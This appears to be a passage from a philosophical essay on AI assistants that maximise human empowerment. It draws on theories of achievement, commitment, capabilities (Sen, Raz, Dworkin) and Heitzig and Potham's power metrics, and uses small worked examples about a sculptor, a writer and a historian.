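Difficulty is less convincing as a measure of how much an achievement is worth. If more difficulty always made an achievement more valuable, an assistant that hid the sculptor's tools would add value to her achievement, as long as she still finished. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) lists needless difficulty, lucky achievements and works of art that took no effort as cases that Bradford's analysis handles badly, and it proposes a competitive account instead. Whichever account is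 right, needless obstacles don't seem to make a finished work more valuable.

Bradford's account also has trouble explaining why the last step matters so much. Someone who abandons a book after 95% of the work has exercised her will almost as much as someone who finishes. If exercising the will is the valuable part, she already has nearly all the value. Keller's view better explains why the last step matters, because the writer's goal was to write the book, and she hasn't achieved it until she finishes. So if an assistant stalls near the end, she has made most of the effort but still hasn't achieved her goal.

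### What a commitment does

A person may commit herself to something long before she finishes it. In *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, Gheaus follows the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun in treating a commitment as a special kind of intention. An ordinary intention to eat at a certain restaurant lapses when somebody suggests a better one. A committed person intends to follow through even when, without the commitment, it would be rational to change her mind. Commitments vary in strength, and the strongest is blind commitment, which nothing could make her reconsider.

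A commitment works by ruling out options. According to Calhoun's "What Good Is Commitment?" (2009), it involves avoiding temptation, not taking up activities that would interfere, suppressing feelings that threaten it, and declining to keep reconsidering it. She writes in summary that it "entails readiness to engage in a set of refusals". Each refusal means forgoing the benefits of an alternative, and Gheaus adds that refusing may also limit a person's own development.

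The refusals are also how the commitment helps, as a small original calculation shows. Suppose a writer could write any of four books, each of which takes five years. Every year there is a 30% chance that something more tempting turns up and she drops the book for good, so she finishes with a probability of $0.7^5$, or 17%. She then commits to one book. She gives away her notes for the other three and turns down whatever comes along, so she is certain to finish. Counting the finished books as outcomes, and ignoring delay, her scores are:

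| Measure | Before committing | After committing |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Individual power (exponent 2) | −3.15 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment assumes she could resist every temptation, so it counts the commitment only as a loss of three books. Individual power accounts for the chance that she gives in, so one book she will finish counts for more than four she would probably abandon. If the chance of temptation were below about 13% a year, she would finish more than half the time without committing, and the commitment would reduce her individual power too.

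She might instead commit only in her own mind and keep her notes. Classical empowerment then stays at 2 bits, because she could still write any of the four. Effective empowerment falls to zero, as it did for the sculptor who was certain to carve the horse, so an assistant that maximises effective empowerment has a reason to weaken her resolve.

### Commitments that create reasons

So far, the commitment has only helped the writer do something she already had reason to do. Chang (2013) argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that it can also give the writer new reasons. Chang focuses on what she calls internal commitments, which a person can make without telling anyone, unlike a promise, which needs somebody to receive it. Most of her examples concern love, but she means the account to cover projects such as writing a book.

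In Chang's main example, you are dating a man called Harry, who is in hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Before you commit to him, emptying it is the nurses' job. After you commit, you may feel you have a special reason to do it yourself. Chang asks what a commitment must be to explain this change.

Chang concludes that to commit to someone in a relationship is to will that their interests be reasons for you, much as a writer can make up a word and give it a meaning. She argues that a commitment isn't a belief that the relationship has special value, because two people with the same evidence could rationally make different choices about whether to commit, and because nobody can simply decide to believe something. It isn't a desire either, since people can't decide to want things, and a middle-aged man can be committed to morning exercises he has no desire to do. An intention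 comes closer, but intending to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no reason to do it.

The comparison is open to challenge, because a person can make up a word just by using it, but a reason is supposed to count in favour of doing something, and it isn't obvious that a person can make something count by willing it. Chang accepts that the will has limits. It can't make wearing red shoes a reason to give away a kidney, because wearing them doesn't count in favour of doing so in the first place. She also holds that only some reasons come from the will. Her view is most plausible where the other reasons leave a choice open, as when two careers are both reasonable and neither is clearly better.

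In such a case, an assistant could go wrong by treating a commitment only as evidence of what the person already preferred. If the writer's past behaviour showed no preference between two books, the assistant might conclude that losing one would hardly matter to her. If Chang is right, that was true only until she committed to one of them.

Chang accepts that a person can withdraw a commitment that depends on her will whenever she chooses, but points out that she may still owe something to others who have come to rely on her. Chang also notes that people can commit themselves to serial murder. Someone's commitment to a project therefore doesn't show that the project is good, or that it is good for her.

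### Living without commitments

Calhoun doubts that a good life needs commitments that define a person, which she calls substantive commitments. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* quotes her definition, which includes commitments that "give shape to a life" or answer the question of what one's life is about. She distinguishes them from normative commitments, which are commitments to values. A person can care about honesty and learning all her life, and act on those values in whatever she does, without tying herself to one career or cause. Calhoun thinks this is enough to make that person the author of her own life.

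Calhoun also questions how useful commitments are in practice. Better offers don't always turn up, so a mere intention often lasts long enough. Gheaus adds that people are reluctant to waste the effort they have put in. Someone well advanced in German may carry on with it even after discovering that she likes Russian better. But Gheaus thinks Calhoun underrates another use of commitment, getting people through the tedious parts. Without it, the learner might put off her German homework indefinitely and not learn Russian either. Gheaus concedes that commitment is usually necessary for goals that take a long time.

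Calhoun developed her position in a 2018 book, *Doing Valuable Time*, where she argues that a meaningful life is one spent on things the person judges worth doing for their own sake. She calls this primary spending of time and contrasts it with entailed spending, such as commuting, which only supports something else. In a review of the book, Kauppinen (2019) points out that, on this view, devotion to a great cause can make a life less meaningful if most of the person's days go on chores. According to Tiberius (2018), who also reviewed the book, Calhoun regards the choice between lasting commitments and provisional plans as a matter of "normative style".

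Kauppinen objects that, on Calhoun's theory of meaning, watching a television series can be as meaningful as brokering peace in the Middle East if the person values each for its own sake. We also know that Nelson Mandela's life was more meaningful than most without checking how many hours he spent on chores. Kauppinen thinks that meaning requires successful engagement with something of value beyond oneself. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that meaning requires commitments, since a person with provisional plans can also do valuable things successfully.

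Gheaus cites a more radical criticism by the philosopher Charles Larmore, who thinks life plans are a mistake. He argues that we can never know in advance what our good will be, and that the best things in life are often ones we didn't pursue. This is the best philosophical argument for keeping options open, and it resembles the economists' point about unforeseen contingencies. It supports an assistant that tells people about opportunities they hadn't considered, but not one that keeps them from finishing things, because unexpected goods also come from finishing, as the couple might find if they had their child.

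*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that people can also commit to the right thing in the wrong way. Someone may refuse to consider any evidence that her project is failing, or continue only because leaving would embarrass her. An assistant that keeps a way out open helps such people. If a person's commitment is strong enough to withstand every temptation to quit, it will also withstand good reasons to quit, and she is badly placed to tell the temptations from the good reasons.

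### Activities that never finish

In *Midlife* (2017), the philosopher Kieran Setiya describes another difficulty for a person who lives for her projects, even if all of them succeed. Some activities, such as walking home or writing a book, aim at an end point. Setiya calls them telic, from the Greek word for an end. Success is still in the future while she is doing them, and once she achieves it, the activity is over and the success is in the past. So by pursuing the projects that give her life meaning, she steadily removes them from her life.

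Setiya's remedy is to also value atelic activities, which have no end point, such as going for a stroll, thinking about history, or spending time with friends. A person can stop doing them but can't use them up by completing them. Pursuing a goal often involves an atelic activity too. A historian who writes a book is also studying the past, and she can keep studying it after the book is done.

Love seems to be an atelic activity. Gheaus argues that it is ideally about the process and doesn't aim at a goal, so the practical reasons for commitment apply to it less well. People also tend to prefer that a partner stay because of spontaneous affection rather than a resolution to stay. Gheaus allows that commitment may save a marriage and many of its goods, but doubts that it can save romantic love. Her criticism applies less to books and statues, because people don't usually care whether a book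 was finished spontaneously.

Setiya argues that finishing a project takes something meaningful out of a person's life, but this isn't advice to leave projects unfinished, and it doesn't justify an assistant that delays the last step. Writing a book has an end point whether or not the writer reaches it, so stretching it out turns it into a telic activity that fails. Counting options doesn't capture the value of atelic activities either. An afternoon two friends spend on a bench together gets the same empowerment score as one they each spend there alone, if they can reach the same places afterwards.

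### A nearly finished book

An invented case brings these arguments together. A historian has worked on a book for eight years and needs six more months to finish it. A foundation offers her a post with a choice of sixteen new topics. If she accepts, she must start now and give up access to an archive she needs for the last chapter, so she will never finish the book. If she declines, she will finish it and then choose from four topics in her present job.

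Before deciding, she has twenty possible outcomes, sixteen topics without the book and four with it, which gives her 4.32 bits of empowerment. Accepting the post leaves sixteen outcomes, a loss of 0.32 bits, and declining it leaves four, a loss of 2.32 bits. An empowerment-based assistant therefore favours the post, however much the book means to her.

We can compare the two choices by their value to her, again using original numbers. Suppose the value to her of a finished book on each new topic is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she can tell which topic is best. The best of sixteen topics is then worth 0.94 on average, and the best of four 0.80. If she has a 50% chance of finishing whichever new book she starts, choosing from sixteen topics instead of four adds 0.07 to the expected value. If she declines, she is 95% likely to finish the present book. Ignoring the six months'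 delay, she should accept only if the present book is worth less than about 0.074 to her, far below the average of 0.5 for a new topic.

This calculation leaves out the eight years she has already spent, so it doesn't rely on the sunk cost fallacy of treating past effort as a reason to continue. Finishing the book is the better choice because it is nearly done. If it had seven years left and the same 50% chance as any new book, the comparison would be much closer, and she might well do better to accept.

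The philosophical arguments bear mostly on what the book is worth to her. If it is her ground project, its worth may exceed the ceiling of 1, since she might have little interest in any of the sixteen topics without it. On Keller's view, finishing has value even if the book is mediocre. On Bradford's account, she has less reason to finish than one might expect, because most of the hard work is behind her and she keeps the value of having done it. A hedonist would consider only how she will feel. If Chang is right, her commitment may settle the matter when the other reasons are close to even.

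Calhoun's view gives the most support to leaving. The last six months of a book are mostly indexing, permissions and proofs, which Calhoun would class as entailed spending, whereas the new post would let her start at once on something she values for its own sake. If provisional plans suit her, she could accept the post without living a worse life. Setiya's point is useful to her whichever she chooses. She should expect to feel a gap when the book is done, but sixteen new topics wouldn't prevent it, since a book on any of them would also end.

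The answer changes if she no longer cares about the book and continues only because she has put so much into it. Its value to her may then be below 0.074, and she should take the post, after settling what she owes to her publisher and anyone else who relied on her. An assistant would find it hard to tell from her behaviour whether she still cares. Tiberius discusses what Calhoun calls normative estrangement, in which a person still holds her values but they no longer move her. The example is Laura Brown, a depressed wife and mother in Michael Cunningham's novel *The Hours*, who has no other life she would rather be leading. A historian in that state might not open her manuscript for months. An assistant that inferred her goals from her actions would conclude that she had given up the book, even though it was still what she most wanted to have written.

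## Whether wellbeing depends on options or on what is done with them

The historian had to weigh a wide choice of topics against one finished book. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, drew a general distinction between what people can do and what they actually do. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, being married or travelling. A capability is a functioning the person could achieve if she chose to. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, identify two claims in the framework built on this distinction: the freedom to achieve wellbeing is of primary moral importance, and wellbeing should be understood in terms of capabilities and functionings. Neither claim settles how much weight to give capabilities and how much to give functionings.

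### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known example compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. They are equally undernourished, but only the one who fasts could eat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, an evaluation must consider both what people achieve and what they are free to achieve.

Adding two well-fed people shows why one measure isn't enough. Suppose the only outcome that counts is whether the person eats today. (The numerical examples in this section are original.)

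| Person | Nourishment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fasts with food in the house | Poor | 1 bit |
| Starves because there is no food | Poor | 0 bits |
| Eats, but could skip the meal | Good | 1 bit |
| Can't refuse being fed through a tube | Good | 0 bits |

Nourishment alone can't distinguish fasting from starving, and empowerment alone can't distinguish starving from being fed through a tube.

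Philosophers disagree about whether to measure how well a life goes by a person's capabilities (the options open to them) or by what they do with those options. One argument for capabilities is that people with the same chances may reasonably want different things, so a monk who owns nothing by choice isn't badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* also cites Sen's finding that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope with it. A list of what they can do would show what they lack even when a satisfaction survey missed it. Empowerment shares this advantage, since it doesn't fall when somebody gives up hope.

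The argument for functionings is that an unused capability may do a person no good. Someone who could see her friends any evening but never does can be as lonely as someone who has no friends.

Sen's concept of a refined functioning includes both what a person does and what she could have done instead. Fasting is then a different functioning from starving, because a person who fasts could have eaten. On this account, a sculptor who carves a horse when she could have carved a lion has achieved something different from one who could only carve a horse. This remains true after she has carved the horse and can no longer carve the lion. Empowerment leaves out this difference because it measures only what she can still do.

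### Ranking menus by counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, apart from how good the items are. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, they start from three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
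- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these axioms leave only one possible ranking, which orders menus by their number of items. By the axiom about single items, a horse alone ties with a lion alone, and an owl alone ties with rubble alone. Adding an owl to both sides of the first tie shows that horse and owl tie with lion and owl. Adding a lion to both sides of the second shows that lion and owl tie with lion and rubble, so horse and owl tie with lion and rubble. The same steps show that any two menus of equal length tie. Since two items beat one, adding a third item to both sides shows that three beat two, and so on.

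Pattanaik and Xu find each axiom plausible but call the resulting principle "naive". Sen objected that, under it, three terrible options give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. The axiom about single items is the easiest to reject because it treats being left with only a horse as no different from being left with only rubble, just as empowerment does.

In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations in this order, because the logarithm of the number of outcomes rises with that number. The logarithm matters only when an assistant has to average or add up scores. Suppose it can give someone five outcomes for certain, or take an even chance of giving her one or sixteen. The gamble has a higher average number of outcomes, 8.5, but a lower average empowerment, 2 bits compared with 2.32 for the certain five. The axioms don't determine which is better, since they only put menus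 in order.

Measuring attainable goals doesn't avoid Sen's objection. Heitzig and Potham include a neutrality axiom, under which a person's power depends on how many goals she can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals they are. They also require power to rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable. If every goal is either certain or impossible, these two requirements alone rank power by the number of attainable goals.

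One alternative is to consider how good the items are. In *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides, Ryan (2012) mentions indirect utility, which is the value of the best item on the menu. But a rule based only on the best item would give no credit for having a choice. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) suggests an intermediate condition. If choice is valuable for its own sake, a menu has some of this value whenever rational people could disagree about which item is best. A menu of a horse and an owl easily meets this condition, but one of a horse and a heap of rubble probably doesn't, so a measure based on the condition would need information about what people could reasonably want.

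Sen's account of capability includes a judgement about what is worth valuing. His summary, quoted in Crooked Timber's *The helicopter view* (2014), refers to "the different things a person has reason to value doing or being". Heitzig and Potham say that the capability approach inspired their measure, but they leave out the "reason to value" qualification so that an AI system doesn't have to make that judgement.

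### Enough options instead of the most

The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people need an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he bases the value of freedom on autonomy. Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that an autonomous person is part-author of her own life. This requires the capacity to choose, an adequate number of significant options, and what Raz describes as independence from coercion and manipulation by other people.

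Raz uses two examples to illustrate how someone can have choices but lack an adequate range of options. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to survive, but he can make only trivial decisions, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a desert island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her, so her choices matter enormously, but they are all about staying alive.

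Counting possible outcomes wrongly gives Joseph Raz's man in the pit more empowerment than a student choosing between four careers. If the man faces ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to scratch his ear, and the model records them all, he has 1,024 possible outcomes, or 10 bits. The student has four, or 2 bits.

Raz thought that wellbeing depends largely on success in worthwhile goals that a person has willingly adopted. In his view, a successful gambler who does nothing but gamble has a less successful life, other things being equal, than a farmer who looks after his livestock. Keller's unrestricted view, from the previous section, would count the gambler's success as a benefit in itself. Both views make wellbeing depend on what people do with their options, but an assistant guided by Raz would also have to judge which goals are worthwhile, and people disagree about that.

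Raz also held that bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people's options can't be adequate without access to bad ones. For a sculptor, being able to spoil the marble might be an example. If an assistant prevents this by correcting her every stroke, she may feel that the sculpture is less her own work.

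Wall gives two reasons to reject the idea that more options are always better for autonomy, even when variety counts as well as number. People have an interest in being able to limit their own future options, for example by marrying. Some options also tempt people away from plans they care about, as the Sirens' song would have done to Ulysses. Wall prefers to ask which range of options would be best for a person, rather than conclude that an adequate range is enough. Wall thinks the answer depends on how worthwhile the options are and whether any of them engage that person.

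Unused options can still matter on Wall's view. Suppose the sculptor carves a horse, then learns that her assistant would have stopped her from carving anything else. She got what she wanted and noticed no obstruction while carving. But Wall holds that autonomy also depends on what a person could have done had she decided differently, so she had less autonomy than she would have had without the assistant's restriction. Her measured empowerment is correctly lower if the calculation includes the assistant's behaviour.

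### When an extra option makes someone worse off

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in his essay *Is more choice better than less?* (1988, first published in 1982) that having an extra option can do harm. He rejects the common argument that it can't because nobody has to use the option. Choosing takes time and effort. It also makes people responsible for results that used to be a matter of luck, and other people may press them to choose in a certain way.

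Pomona College's course notes on the essay discuss prenatal testing. Parents who can learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome, and can legally end the pregnancy, have a choice that earlier parents didn't. Even if they decline the test, they can't go back to a situation in which having the child wasn't their decision.

An option can also harm people who don't use it, because others have it too. Dworkin uses this point against the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing principles for their society would want the most extensive liberty because they needn't exercise it. Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice* that everyone else would get the same liberty, so a person might object to it even if she never used her own.

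Green's class also discussed how control over information about oneself can be harmful. Suppose an insurer that can't see medical records charges everyone \$100. It then lets customers show their records if they wish. Healthy customers do so and pay less. The insurer assumes the rest have something to hide and charges them \$150. A customer in poor health used to have one possible outcome and now has two, showing her record or keeping it private. Her empowerment has risen from 0 bits to 1, but she pays \$50 more either way.

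Individual power accounts for one drawback of extra choice, the mistakes people make with long menus, but not for responsibility, social pressure or worse prices.

Dworkin's examples show that more choice can be worse, but they don't show that it usually is. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments on whether having many options makes people choose badly or feel less satisfied. The average effect was almost zero, with harm in some experiments and a benefit in others. Most of the experiments involved consumer products, so they are weak evidence about decisions like the one in the prenatal case.

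### In what sense power is essential

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* claims in its abstract that power, meaning the ability to pursue diverse goals, "is essential for wellbeing". It gives no argument for this, and the sentence does not appear in the abstract of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper. Both papers say that several moral traditions support a duty to empower others, but this duty needn't rest on wellbeing. Wall points out that many people think a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would clearly be better for the patient.

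"Essential" could mean that power is sufficient for wellbeing, that wellbeing is proportional to it, or that it is necessary.

Power clearly isn't sufficient. Elina Makropulos had centuries of options and no reason to use them.

The best evidence that wellbeing rises in proportion to empowerment comes from income. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) found that life satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, in rich countries as well as poor ones. In the wallet example, doubling a large number of coins adds about 1 bit, so this finding fits the idea that each bit of empowerment adds the same amount of wellbeing. But people spend most of their income, so the finding doesn't show whether the benefit comes from being able to buy things or from having bought them. Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found that people were happier in countries where more of them felt free to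 choose, but feeling free isn't the same as having many options, and happiness may make people feel freer.

Three cases also directly contradict the claim that wellbeing is proportional to power. The insurance customer gained one bit of power but lost money. The man in the pit has five times as many bits as the student, but nobody would say that his life is going better than the student's, let alone five times as well. When the sculptor carves the horse she wants, her life improves but her power falls to zero.

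Whether wellbeing requires power depends on the person's circumstances and on which part of wellbeing is in question. An infant or a contented patient near death can have some wellbeing with almost no power. Wall describes a person who has exactly the life she wants but had no control over getting it. Her life lacks autonomy, but Wall treats autonomy as one of several components of wellbeing, so she may still be doing well overall. Raz himself thought autonomy essential mainly for people in societies like ours, where work, marriage and much else depend on individual choice.

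Anyone who achieves a goal through her own efforts must have been able to achieve it beforehand. This supports having the power to reach that goal, but not the power to reach many others, and it doesn't require her to keep the power afterwards.

The arguments therefore support the limited claim that people in modern societies usually need a range of worthwhile options over their lives to live fully well. They don't need the widest range or to keep every option until the end, so a life can include many irreversible choices and still meet this condition.

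### A minimum level of power

An assistant could follow this weaker claim by protecting a minimum level of power instead of maximising power. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue another aim on condition that long-term human power never falls, or never falls below where it started. Either condition, applied to the sculptor's present power, would forbid carving the horse, because carving it lowers her power permanently. A fixed minimum could allow it. If 1,000 unrelated outcomes are also open to her, she keeps 9.97 bits of power after carving the horse, which would satisfy a minimum of 9 bits, for example.

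Heitzig and Potham's main objective already gives less weight to power that a person has in abundance. Under the penalty from the earlier examples, someone who can attain $k$ goals for certain adds $1/k$ at each step, ignoring delay. If the finished horse lasts forever and the assistant's discount factor is 0.99, carving the horse adds these amounts to the total penalty, compared with leaving the block uncut:

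| What else the sculptor can do | Penalty per step before and after | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 and 1 | 79 |
| 1,000 unrelated outcomes | 0.0002 and 0.001 | 0.079 |

Under plain empowerment, the loss is 2.32 bits per step in both cases. Under the penalty, a reward of 1 for finishing the horse would be enough for the assistant to help a sculptor who has plenty of other options. The assistant would still resist strongly if she had nothing else, even though the horse would then be especially likely to be her ground project.

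A minimum measured in bits also doesn't reflect whether the remaining options are worth having. The man in the pit has 10 bits and would meet the minimum of 9, while the student with four careers to choose from would not. To protect an adequate range in Raz's sense, a designer would need a list of significant options. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because compiling them is difficult and an AI system would have to understand what the options mean to people. Asking people which options they would hate to lose would be easier, but the assistant would then depend on knowing what people value.
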